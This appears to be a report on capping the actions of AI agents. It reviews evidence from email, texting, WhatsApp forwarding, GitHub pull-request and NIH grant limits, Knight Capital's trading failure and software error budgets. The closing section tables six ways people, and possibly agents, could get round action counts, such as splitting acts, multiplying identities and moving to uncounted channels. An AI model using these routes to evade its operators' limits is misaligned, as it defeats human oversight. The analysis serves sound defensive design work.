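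These limits fail if an agent can start more agents. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The ninth round alone would add 19,683 agents. GitHub therefore lets a workflow assign work to only one further agent by default. If a project raises that number, GitHub still imposes a ten-second delay between assignments, which users cannot switch off. An operator also has to count each new agent's actions against the budget of whoever started it, or each new agent would bring a new allowance.

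Twenty colluding accounts could still use up the common pool without exceeding the total, leaving nothing in it for honest users. Only the fraud team's 500 reserved units would be safe, which is the best argument for leaving some units idle. When a budget runs out, the operator should find and block the account responsible before granting more units. Otherwise the looping instance may use those up too.

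## Have caps on messages and pull requests worked?

Several organisations already cap emails, texts, code proposals or grant applications, mostly to protect the people who have to read them. A limit on an account also applies to any AI agent using it. There is little evidence that these caps work. WhatsApp has published figures for its limits on forwarding, and independent studies suggest that those limits mainly slowed viral messages rather than stopping them. The evidence on the other caps consists of forecasts, complaints and testimonials.

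### Microsoft's cap on outside email

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, limits each mailbox to 10,000 recipients in any 24 hours. Microsoft does not support bulk email on the service, but for years this was almost its only means of preventing it. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) announced a second limit, which covers all of an organisation's mailboxes together and counts only recipients outside the organisation. In any 24 hours, an organisation may send to at most

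500 × L^0.7 + 9,500

outside recipients, where L is the number of email licences it has bought. Because the exponent is below one, the cap grows more slowly than the organisation. Ten times as many licences multiply the first term by only about five.

| Licences | Cap for the organisation | Cap per licence | Total if only mailbox limits applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
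| 100 | 22,059 | 221 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 72,446 | 72 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 324,979 | 32 | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 1,590,639 | 16 | 1 billion |

The last column, which assumes one mailbox per licence, shows how little the mailbox limits restrained a large organisation. A company with 1,000 licences could run 3,000 agents that each email 20 outsiders a day, but not 3,000 that each email 25.

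Microsoft counts each delivery as one unit, so 1,000 messages to one person use 1,000 units. A single message to one of the organisation's own mailing lists with 1,000 outside members also uses 1,000, because the software first expands those lists, including any lists inside them. A list that someone else hosts presumably counts as a single address. Some companies route their mail through an outside service that adds signatures, and Microsoft at first counted those messages more than once.

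The exemptions cover automatic replies, delivery reports, archive copies, notifications from Microsoft's own applications, and mail sent through Azure Communication Services, a paid Microsoft product for bulk messages. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) told customers to expect more limits and more ways to pay to avoid them. A cap on one channel does little to stop abuse if a sender can buy access to another. One administrator, commenting on a later Microsoft post, complained that spammers were already using Azure Communication Services for phishing, though this is a single complaint.

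Microsoft started with its smallest customers, enforcing the cap for organisations with up to 25 licences from 3 April 2025 and for those with up to 500 by the end of that month. Practical 365's *After March 31, 2025, Exchange Online Meters Outbound Email to External Recipients* criticised the company for giving administrators about a week's notice. Microsoft then postponed enforcement for larger customers, according to a notice reproduced in PUPUWEB's *Resuming rollout of Exchange Online tenant outbound email limits* (2026). Enforcement resumed on 11 March 2026 and reached organisations with more than 10,000 licences on 22 April. US government customers were due to follow from September, but AdminDroid's *New tenant outbound email limits for external recipients in Exchange Online* reports another postponement.

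Microsoft has since tightened the cap for accounts that cost little to create. Under *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a new organisation gets 10% of the normal cap in its first month and 25% in its second, which also reduces the gain from splitting one organisation into many. The cap for trial customers fell from 5,000 recipients a day to 500. The formula now raises the number of free school licences to the power of 0.3. A school with 10,000 free licences and no paid ones may therefore email about 17,400 outsiders a day, while a business with 10,000 paid licences may email about 325,000.

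None of these announcements includes figures for how much spam left the service before or after the cap. Microsoft said, based on its own usage data, that most customers would not notice the cap. That may well be true, but Microsoft planned and then dropped a second cap, which shows that such forecasts are a poor guide to the burden a cap imposes.

#### The mailbox cap that Microsoft abandoned

In 2024 Microsoft proposed limiting each mailbox to 2,000 outside recipients a day. *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* describes this as a sublimit within the existing limit of 10,000. After repeated delays, the company cancelled the mailbox limit in January 2026 but kept its cap on whole organisations. According to *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026), customers had said that the mailbox limit created "significant operational challenges".

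*Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) refers to data showing that few mailboxes would have exceeded the proposed limit of 2,000 external recipients a day. But some of those mailboxes sent messages that a business depended on. Once a year, one reader's organisation sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days, or about 7,600 a day, nearly four times the limit. Another reader works for a local government that has to write to large numbers of residents. Microsoft's alternative, a paid bulk email service, took many technical steps to set up, while staff were used to sending such notices from Outlook in seconds.

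The renewal notices would fit within even the smallest organisation's cap of 10,000 if the other mailboxes sent little that week. A busy mailbox can send more under a shared cap than it could if the same total were divided evenly among the mailboxes.

A shared cap can block legitimate mail. When an organisation reaches its cap, Microsoft rejects all its mail to outsiders until the 24-hour count drops, which can take up to a day. In a company with 1,000 licences, eight hijacked mailboxes sending at their individual limits would be enough to block everyone else's external mail. When Microsoft announced the cap, it had no alert for administrators approaching it, but planned to add one at 80%.

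### T-Mobile's cap on business texts

T-Mobile, one of the three big US mobile carriers, limits how many texts a business may send to its subscribers in a day. The business first registers as a "brand" under its tax number. Two companies that send texts on behalf of businesses describe the same tiers, in Bandwidth's *T-Mobile 10DLC* and Twilio's *T-Mobile Daily Message Limits for Long Code Messaging with A2P 10DLC*. They depend on a trust score that an outside firm assigns:

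| Trust score | Texts per day to T-Mobile subscribers |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | 2,000 |
| 25–49 | 10,000 |
| 50–74 | 40,000 |
| 75–100 | 200,000 |

T-Mobile lets a brand that has not been vetted send 2,000 texts a day, and a sole trader 1,000. Companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large listed American firms, get 200,000 without vetting. Twilio's page is several years old, but its *T-Mobile A2P 10DLC Daily Limit Warning Error Codes 30025, 30026, and 30027* (2026) confirms that T-Mobile was still rejecting texts over the limit in May. AT&T limits how fast each messaging campaign can send rather than how much a brand sends in a day, according to OpenMarket's *Before You Begin*.

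The cap is measured in segments, and phone networks split long texts into several. Each picture message also counts toward the cap. The count resets at midnight Pacific time, whereas Microsoft uses a sliding window.

If a business sends texts through both its own software and a customer-support company, T-Mobile counts them toward a single cap. Most platforms can't combine usage across services this way. T-Mobile can because it delivers every text sent to its subscribers and because registration attaches the same tax number to both services. It can't count texts sent to other carriers' subscribers.

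The budget applies to the business named in the text, not to whoever runs the software. Bandwidth gives the example of a software company that serves hundreds of dental offices, each of which has to register separately. If one AI agent sent appointment reminders for 300 such offices, it could send 600,000 texts a day to T-Mobile subscribers even if every office was in the lowest tier. Separate budgets make sense for stopping spam, since the offices have different patients, but they would not keep a fault in the agent from affecting all 300 offices.

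Public safety campaigns, verified government bodies and political campaigns that have verified their identity can all send texts without a cap, although many people find political texts as unwelcome as advertising. The scores, too, seem to measure how well a sender has identified itself. Twilio's *Increased MMS rate limits for A2P 10DLC Phone Numbers in the U.S* (2026) describes a trust score, used to set sending speed, as reflecting the quality and completeness of a company's registration. Such a score shows that the carrier knows who is responsible for the texts, but it is weaker evidence that anyone wants them.

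Neither Bandwidth nor Twilio gives figures for unwanted texts before and after the cap, so its benefit is an assumption. Some of its drawbacks are clearer. T-Mobile rejects texts over the limit, and OpenMarket warns that senders cannot retry them. Twilio's *30027* advises businesses that occasionally reach the cap to put login codes ahead of marketing, since customers can't log in without them. Twilio has also stopped sending warnings at 50% and 70% of the cap. A business that uses several texting services has to add up its own usage across all of them. It can pay $500 for a special review to get more than its tier allows, but the review generally takes about two months, which is too slow for an emergency and for most seasonal peaks.

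### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, so it limits forwarding instead of blocking rumours by their content. In July 2018, after false rumours had contributed to mob killings in India, it began a test there that let users forward a message to at most five chats at once, compared with 20 elsewhere. It extended the limit of five to everyone in January 2019, according to an update to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it began letting users forward messages that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time.

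According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one whenever someone forwards the message. The counter does not show who sent the message, so WhatsApp can apply its forwarding rule without keeping a central record of who wrote to whom.

The stricter one-chat rule depends on how many times in a row people have forwarded a message, not on the number of copies, and it starts at five. Suppose that one person in each chat forwards a message to five new chats. The message will have reached 5^5 = 3,125 chats after five rounds, when the one-chat rule begins to apply. With the old limit of 20, five rounds would have reached 3.2 million chats. Real numbers would be much lower because groups overlap, but the example shows how a small change in a per-person limit can greatly reduce a total that nobody counts. The limit also applies to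 each act of forwarding rather than to a day's total. Poynter (2018) pointed out early on that users might simply go back and forward the same message to another five chats.

#### What the company measured

WhatsApp first said only that its five-chat forwarding limit had "significantly reduced" forwarding. A later WhatsApp blog post reported that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide. About two weeks after introducing the one-chat rule, WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

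These are the only before-and-after figures for any of the message caps here, and the company that set the limits published them without data or a method. The 70% figure covers two weeks at the start of a pandemic, when people's habits were changing quickly anyway. It also counts only messages with the "forwarded many times" label, which users can remove. By 2018, fact-checkers in Brazil had seen people save a picture to their phones and send it again as if it were new, which resets the forwarding count.

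In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) collected about 10 million messages from 1,101 public Brazilian groups devoted to politics and looked for copies of the same pictures, videos and other media. Where WhatsApp had labelled an item as forwarded many times, 59% of its duplicates had no label, so the one-chat rule did not apply to them. If nobody had removed labels before the rule and 59% of copies lost them afterwards, the number of labelled messages would have fallen by 59% without any fall in the number of copies. People were already removing labels before the rule, but some of the 70% fall may still reflect lost labels rather than fewer messages.

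#### Slowed or stopped?

The best study of this question is a simulation, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). Melo, Vieira and colleagues mapped public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, connecting any two groups that shared a member. India's network was by far the largest, with 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users. In the simulation, one random user sent a message, and everyone in a group that received it had some chance of forwarding it, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

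With the limit of five, the message took longer to spread, but a sufficiently viral one still reached the whole network. The size of the delay is a little uncertain, because the results section describes spread as about ten times slower, while the conclusion mentions delays of up to a hundred times compared with the limit of 256. The message could still spread quickly at first. When Melo, Vieira and colleagues used the real gaps between posts in the Indian groups, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five. In Brazil about half had seen it within two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%.

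A delay can still reduce how many people a message reaches, because people lose interest. About 80% of the images in these groups disappeared within two days. In the simulation, a message reached more than half the users only if it stayed interesting for around 100 steps. A delay also gives fact-checkers time to respond. The limit therefore probably works best against moderately interesting rumours and worst against the alarming ones that caused WhatsApp to act. The study covers only public groups, where strangers mix and messages travel easily, and it predates the one-chat rule.

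Nobody outside WhatsApp has been able to compare real forwarding before and after it set a forwarding limit of five. Poynter (2019) quotes the researcher Fabrício Benevenuto as saying that no one knew whether WhatsApp had tested the limit or how effective it was. WhatsApp had in fact described a six-month test, but had not published results that anyone could check.

*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) studied more than 5 million messages that 3,500 people in northern India donated from their groups in 2023 and 2024. About 74,000 of the messages, or roughly 1.5%, had been forwarded at least five times. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes the tool for collecting such donations, gives a similar share of about 1% for both India and Brazil. There is no matching sample from before WhatsApp limited forwarding, so the share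 may have been just as low in 2017.

A fact-checker labelled a sample of these widely forwarded items and found 1,149 pieces of ordinary content, such as greetings, advertisements, religious messages and local news, and 628 pieces of misinformation, hate speech or propaganda. Roughly two-thirds of what the one-chat rule slowed in this sample was therefore harmless. The rule inconveniences honest users only mildly, though, since they can still forward to one chat after another.

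The harmful items also spread further. In a model by Liu and colleagues, an average piece of propaganda passes from one group to 3.82 others and does so 4.92 times in a row, while an ordinary viral message passes to 3.47 others 4.77 times in a row. These small differences compound, so by these averages the propaganda would reach nearly twice as many groups. The estimates rest on a sample of perhaps 2% of groups. Still, a limit that treats all messages alike lets the most harmful ones keep spreading further than the rest.

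#### A cap on unanswered messages

In October 2025 WhatsApp announced a trial of a different kind of limit, a monthly cap on messages to people who do not reply. Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients* reports that every message from a person or business counts, including repeated messages to the same recipient. If the recipient replies, WhatsApp subtracts those messages from the total. 9to5Mac quotes an example in which someone meets a new contact at a conference and sends them three messages, all of which count toward the cap until the contact replies.

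WhatsApp's cap is a real monthly budget, and the sender gets a unit back when a recipient replies. This is better than counting every message, because a reply is some evidence that the recipient wanted to hear from the sender. The evidence is imperfect, since a pharmacy's agent that tells customers their prescriptions are ready will get few replies, while a fraudster gets a unit back from every victim who answers. The cap also applies to each account separately, and a reader of MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) objected that spammers would just open more accounts. WhatsApp was still testing different limits and did not disclose them. It said that ordinary users would not normally reach the cap, but gave no results to support this.

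### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

Agents now produce large numbers of pull requests. An agent can write one in seconds, but a project's maintainers, the volunteers who look after its code, need about as long as ever to review it. Some projects have responded drastically. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, the makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed them, and Ghostty, a program for typing commands, moved towards accepting code only by invitation.

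In June 2026 GitHub gave maintainers a milder option. They can limit how many pull requests any one outsider (a user without permission to change the project directly) can have open at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests from an AI agent count towards the limit of the person who runs it. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any other powers. Each project chooses its own limit.

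This cap counts the pull requests a contributor has waiting for review, not all those they have submitted. With a limit of three, a contributor can submit about 1,000 a year if maintainers deal with each one within a day, but only about 36 if they take a month. The cap therefore adjusts to the reviewers' capacity, unlike a fixed daily limit. However, contributors can get around it by closing their own unreviewed pull requests and opening new ones.

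GitHub's pull request limit does not cap the total number of pull requests, and it applies only within a single project. GitHub admits that the limit "does nothing" about someone who opens pull requests across hundreds of projects, and is considering controls that would cover several projects at once.

GitHub says in the title of its post that the limits are "cutting down the noise", but the post offers three testimonials and no measurements to support this. A maintainer of AutoGPT, a project for building agents, says that the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again, and expects it to help with the backlog. A maintainer of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says that it keeps contributions to a level the team can handle. The third testimonial, from the agent project OpenClaw, expresses gratitude for the feature but describes no results. GitHub built the feature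 and was unlikely to publish complaints in its own announcement.

GitHub should be able to measure the effect without much difficulty by comparing review times, and the share of outsiders' pull requests that maintainers accept, before and after each project turned on the limit. Site-wide totals would not show the effect clearly, since most projects may not use the limit.

GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can hinder well-meaning first-time contributors the most. A newcomer cannot yet be on anyone's list of trusted people. Partly for this reason, GitHub made the limit optional, and it plans to exempt people automatically if, for instance, they have already had a pull request accepted.

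### NIH's limit on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, capped applications explicitly because of AI. Its notice in the Federal Register, NIH (2025), reports evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Scientists review these applications and may not use AI to do so. Since the round of 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Under the same policy, it rejects applications that AI has substantially written.

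New applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions all count, so a scientist who is rejected and reapplies has used two of the six. Training grants and conference grants are exempt. An application with several leaders counts against each of them, which prevents a team from avoiding the cap by taking turns as the named leader. UC Davis told its researchers that leading one part of a large joint grant also counts, but that working on another institution's grant without being one of its named leaders does not. NIH assigns applications to years by when its advisory councils consider them, so Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that those submitted from 25 September 2025 already counted towards 2026.

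NIH expected the cap to affect few people. *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says that only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six applications. That figure predates the cap, so it doesn't measure what the cap achieved. Some of these applicants may have been mass-producing applications with AI, while others may run large laboratories that depend on many grants. UC Davis reported "definite concern" that the policy would hurt some investigators.

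Like the other per-person limits, NIH's cap of six applications a year restricts the heaviest applicants but doesn't limit the total number of applications. A person who would have submitted 40 can submit only six. But if AI led scientists who now apply twice a year to apply six times, NIH would get three times as many applications from them, all within the rules.

It is unclear whether that is happening at NIH. *AI-Assisted Applications Strain Research Funders, Funding Forward Post Finds* (Smith, 2026) cites a figure from the publisher Elsevier that grant applications have risen 57% since 2022. That figure covers research funders in general and starts three years before the cap, so it shows the pressure on reviewers but doesn't measure the effect of limiting applications.

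NIH's numbers would be hard to interpret even if it published a comparison. The government shut down six days after the cap took effect, from 1 October to 11 November 2025. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (Association of American Medical Colleges, 2026) finds that NIH awarded fewer grants in 2025 and fewer again in 2026, and took longer to make decisions. With fewer grants available, scientists may apply more often to improve their chances, or give up and apply elsewhere, and either change could hide the cap's effect. The ban on AI-written applications began the same day as the cap, so their effects would be impossible to separate. NIH has also proposed a cap on how many research grants one investigator may hold at once, and has published a response to the comments it received (NIH, 2026).

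## Have caps on trading orders and software releases worked?

A faulty trading program can use up a company's capital before anyone finds the cause, so a cap on orders has to stop them automatically. The best evidence for this comes from a firm that had set a limit but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software traded shares that nobody had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

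Knight's router took customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more child orders. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the missed server, which still ran the old code, the setting still switched on Power Peg.

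Power Peg originally had a small budget. It counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, the server kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. The router obtained 4 million executions from 212 parent orders, at nearly 1,500 a second. The average execution was only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would have done little.

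Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not linked the account to any automated control, so the router kept sending orders.

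Knight's senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed trades only after they happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, gave no alerts and did not display the limits. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

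A connected limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, which on a $2 million position would have been $140,000. Even if the limit had taken a full minute to act, the loss at that rate would have been about $10 million. These estimates are rough because Knight's own trades moved prices, and a smaller position would have moved them less.

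Counting orders would also have helped. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a generous cap of 1,000 child orders per parent would have stopped the router at 212,000 orders, about a twentieth of the number of executions it obtained.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, and it paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

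### Rules that put the check at the broker

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Its main requirements had applied to Knight for months before the failure. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the text of the rule, requires a broker to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself. This is an aggregate budget in dollars. The broker must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have implausible prices or sizes.

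Counting at the broker makes sense because the broker sees a customer's orders to every exchange it connects to. The rule requires the broker to keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot leave a customer to enforce its own limit. The broker chooses the thresholds, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the department had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An operator of AI agents could easily make the same mistake by testing each limit without checking whether an agent could bypass them all.

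The EU's rules are more explicit about what firms must count. Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to cap the price, value and size of their orders, and the number of messages they send to submit, change or cancel orders. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits, by contrast, did not include orders that exchanges had not yet filled.

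RTS 6 also requires a throttle on repeated execution, which counts how many times a trading strategy has been applied and, after a pre-set number, disables the system until a designated member of staff switches it back on. If Knight had counted each child order as a repetition, such a throttle would probably have stopped Power Peg. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

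Exchanges provide a second check, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit the number of orders each member sends per second. Article 15 of RTS 6 does not specify how many messages or repetitions a firm may allow, so a firm could formally comply by setting a cap too high to have any effect. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 and later issued a briefing meant to make national supervision more consistent.

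### Order thresholds in China and India

China and India have published numbers. They differ greatly in what happens when a trader reaches them.

| Where | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges | 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day, from one account | Extra reporting, closer supervision and possibly higher fees |
| Shanghai's planned trading system | 50 orders a second for each "flow-rate right" a firm holds | The exchange's server limits the rate |
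| India | 10 orders a second on each exchange | The broker rejects the excess unless the algorithm is registered |

The Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) has applied its thresholds of 300 and 20,000 since 7 July 2025. An account that reaches either one counts as a high-frequency trader, although English summaries such as Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025) say "over" 300 and 20,000. The account's owner must then report where its servers are, how it tested its system and what it will do if the system fails. The exchange may punish abnormal trading by such accounts more severely and may charge them for traffic and cancellations.

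None of these measures blocks further orders. An account sending 300 orders a second would reach the daily threshold in 67 seconds and could keep going. Other rules do allow trading to be stopped. For example, a broker must be able to refuse a client's orders after a major malfunction, and the exchange can suspend an account. But someone has to notice the problem first, and Knight's staff failed to stop theirs even though they noticed it almost immediately.

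Shanghai's less conspicuous reporting requirement may be more useful. Everyone who trades by program there must report their highest order rate and highest daily number of orders in advance. The exchange regularly compares actual trading with these reports, and a mismatch can lead to anything from a warning to a suspension. Operators of AI agents could give platforms similar figures to show what is normal for each operator.

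环球网's *沪深交易所7月7日起对程序化交易实行实时监控* reports that the exchanges' stated reasons include the risk that a program error could produce a flood of wrong orders and endanger their systems. The possible charges have a broader purpose. Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024) reports that China's securities regulator proposed them to slow trading by raising costs.

Like other per-account limits, the Chinese thresholds do not cap the total across accounts, although Shanghai prohibits institutions from splitting their investment products to escape monitoring for abnormal trading. Investors can also bet on Chinese shares without holding them, through contracts called swaps. According to *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* (Yang, 2026), it remains unclear whether swap positions should be added up by broker or across a whole institution.

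The Shanghai Stock Exchange plans a stricter limit but has not announced a start date. A firm with 20 flow-rate rights could send at most 1,000 orders a second, according to the exchange's technical guide for trading firms, *新竞价新综业若干技术调整市场参与人技术实施指南* (上海证券交易所, 2026). In October, four Chinese futures exchanges proposed penalties for breaking their program-trading rules, from warnings to a market ban, according to 金融界's *事关程序化交易！四家期交所，最新发布* (2026).

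India's limit targets retail investors who connect their own software to a broker. In February 2025 the market regulator, SEBI, decided that these investors would have to register an algorithm only if it exceeded a certain order rate. Finsec Law Advisors reports that the brokers' industry standards then set that rate at 10 orders a second per exchange. Both new orders and changes to existing ones count toward the rate, according to FYERS's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules and Regulations in India*. After several postponements, the framework took full effect on 1 April 2026.

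*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange, counts every order that a client's software sends through a broker's programming interface as algorithmic and requires it to carry a tag, even if the client stays below the threshold. Slower algorithms share a generic identifier, while faster ones need their own registration. The tag shows that software placed the order, but not which AI model, if any, was involved.

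Brokers must reject orders above the limit from unregistered algorithms, according to Kotak Neo's *NSE's New Retail Algo Trading Rules*. Another broker, FYERS, says only that it "may" reject them, in its customer page *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*. India caps the rate of orders but not the daily total, so a program sending 10 orders a second could place 225,000 in a trading day of six and a quarter hours. That is more than eleven times the number that makes an account a high-frequency trader in Shanghai.

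Neither country seems to have published figures on trading errors before and after the thresholds took effect, so outsiders can't tell whether the thresholds have prevented any.

### What happened when markets charged for messages

The evidence on fees is better than the evidence on caps, because economists could compare markets before and after a fee began. In April 2012, the body that then regulated Canadian brokers began charging for every message, including cancellations, to recover part of its costs. *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that message traffic from algorithms fell by 30% and that the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, widened by 9%.

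The likely reason is that many messages are useful. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell throughout the day, have to update their offers whenever conditions change. If each update costs money, they update less often and protect themselves by quoting worse prices. But the fee covered the whole Canadian market from the same day, so its effect is harder to separate from anything else that changed that spring.

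The Italian stock exchange introduced a different charge in the same month, for traders who sent too many orders for each trade they completed. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity*, found that liquidity worsened, with far fewer shares on offer at the quoted prices. When fewer shares are on offer, large trades move the price more.

Norway got a better result with a similar fee. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots*, found that traders on the Oslo exchange sent fewer orders per trade after it introduced a fee in 2012, while spreads, depth and volatility hardly changed. They attribute this to the fee's design, which exempted the kinds of order that help other traders. India similarly exempted market makers' algorithmic orders from its penalties for high order-to-trade ratios from April 2026, according to Outlook Money's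 *Sebi Revises Order-To-Trade Ratio Framework For Algo Trading*.

These studies measured market quality on ordinary days, not protection against runaway software. A fee affects every message, whereas a cap set at ten times a firm's normal peak has no effect until something has gone badly wrong. The Canadian and Italian results are therefore reason for caution about tight budgets and per-action charges, but much weaker evidence against an emergency limit.

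### Error budgets for software releases

A widely used budget at software companies limits releases according to how often a service fails, rather than how many releases a team makes. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes it. A team first sets a target for its service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. If the service receives a million requests in that time, 1,000 may fail. Until failures exceed 1,000, the team can release as often as it likes. After that, Google's example policy stops all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target.

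An error budget measures damage, so one bad release can use all of it even if five hundred harmless ones used none. Suppose a service receives a million requests in four weeks, or about 1,500 an hour, and its budget allows 1,000 of them to fail. A release that breaks every request would exhaust the budget in 40 minutes. If the team first released the same fault to 1% of users, the budget would last about 67 hours. The budget therefore gives teams a reason to release gradually, which a cap on the number of releases does not.

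Its disadvantage is that, like the circuit breaker in the purchasing simulation, it takes effect only after damage has been done. It therefore suits failures that users can fix by reloading a page better than payments that nobody can recover. It also misses harm that the software does not record as failure. All of Knight's 4 million unwanted executions were technically successful, so they might not have used any of a budget for failed orders. As with other shared budgets, one agent's bad release can also block every other agent's releases.

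### Would a cap make releases larger and riskier?

Many software engineers would object to any cap on the number of releases, because a cap encourages teams to save up changes. Suppose agents finish 20 changes a day and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If they release each change separately, a release fails 1% of the time, and the cause is almost certainly the change just made. If a cap forces them to release all 20 together, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, and there are 20 possible causes. The expected number of faulty changes is the same in both cases, but a failure in the larger release takes longer to diagnose, and withdrawing that release also withdraws the changes that worked.

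Survey evidence broadly supports small, frequent releases. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams every year on how often they release and how often a release causes a failure that needs fixing. In its 2024 report, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, teams that released whenever they wanted reported a failure rate of 5%, compared with 40% for those that released between once a month and once every six months. But teams that released between daily and weekly reported a rate of 20%, twice that of the next slower group.

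DORA's comparison does not prove that frequent releases cause fewer failures. Teams with good automatic tests can safely release often and would probably have fewer failures at any pace. DORA also grouped the teams partly by failure rate, so some of the difference in failure rates between groups comes from the method.

The same report estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of its releases. DORA suggested that this was because AI makes code so quick to write that each change grows larger. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, linked AI use to faster delivery but still to less stability. Both reports rely on what people said about their own teams, and they predate most of the growth in agents' pull requests. If DORA's explanation is right, a cap that encourages even larger changes would make releases less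 stable.

The case for small releases depends on somebody being able to notice a failed release and reverse it before many more follow. Suppose a fault takes 30 minutes to show up. A team that releases five times a day will usually have released nothing else by then. Agents that release every minute will have added 30 more changes, and any of them may be the cause or may depend on the faulty one. The fault is then nearly as hard to trace and reverse as it would be in one large release.

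A cap therefore makes most sense for releases that nobody reviews. An operator could leave reviewed releases uncapped and allow each service one unreviewed release every 30 minutes, so that faults have time to appear before the next change. Agents could put more changes into each release, so the operator would also have to limit the size of a release or the share of users who get it first.

A limit on the number of releases would not have prevented Knight's failure. Knight made only one release, in stages over several days, and the failure occurred because it missed a server. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server and prevented the failure.

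## How do action categories get gamed?

Knight's router exceeded its limits by mistake. But a cap that holds back valuable work gives people, and possibly agents, a reason to get more done per counted unit. They can do this in six main ways.

| Way round the count | Counting rule that answers it | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one large act into small ones | Add up related acts over a period | Someone has to know that they are related |
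| Bundling many acts into one | Count effects where they arrive | Depends on records at the receiving end |
| Relabelling an act as a cheaper kind | Charge mixed or unclear acts at the highest rate | Overcharges honest work |
| Multiplying identities | Give each real owner one budget | Owners are hard to identify |
| Passing the act to a person or another model | Charge whoever started the chain | The link is often invisible |
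| Moving to a channel that nobody counts | Block every channel without a counter | Blocks useful channels too |

### Splitting

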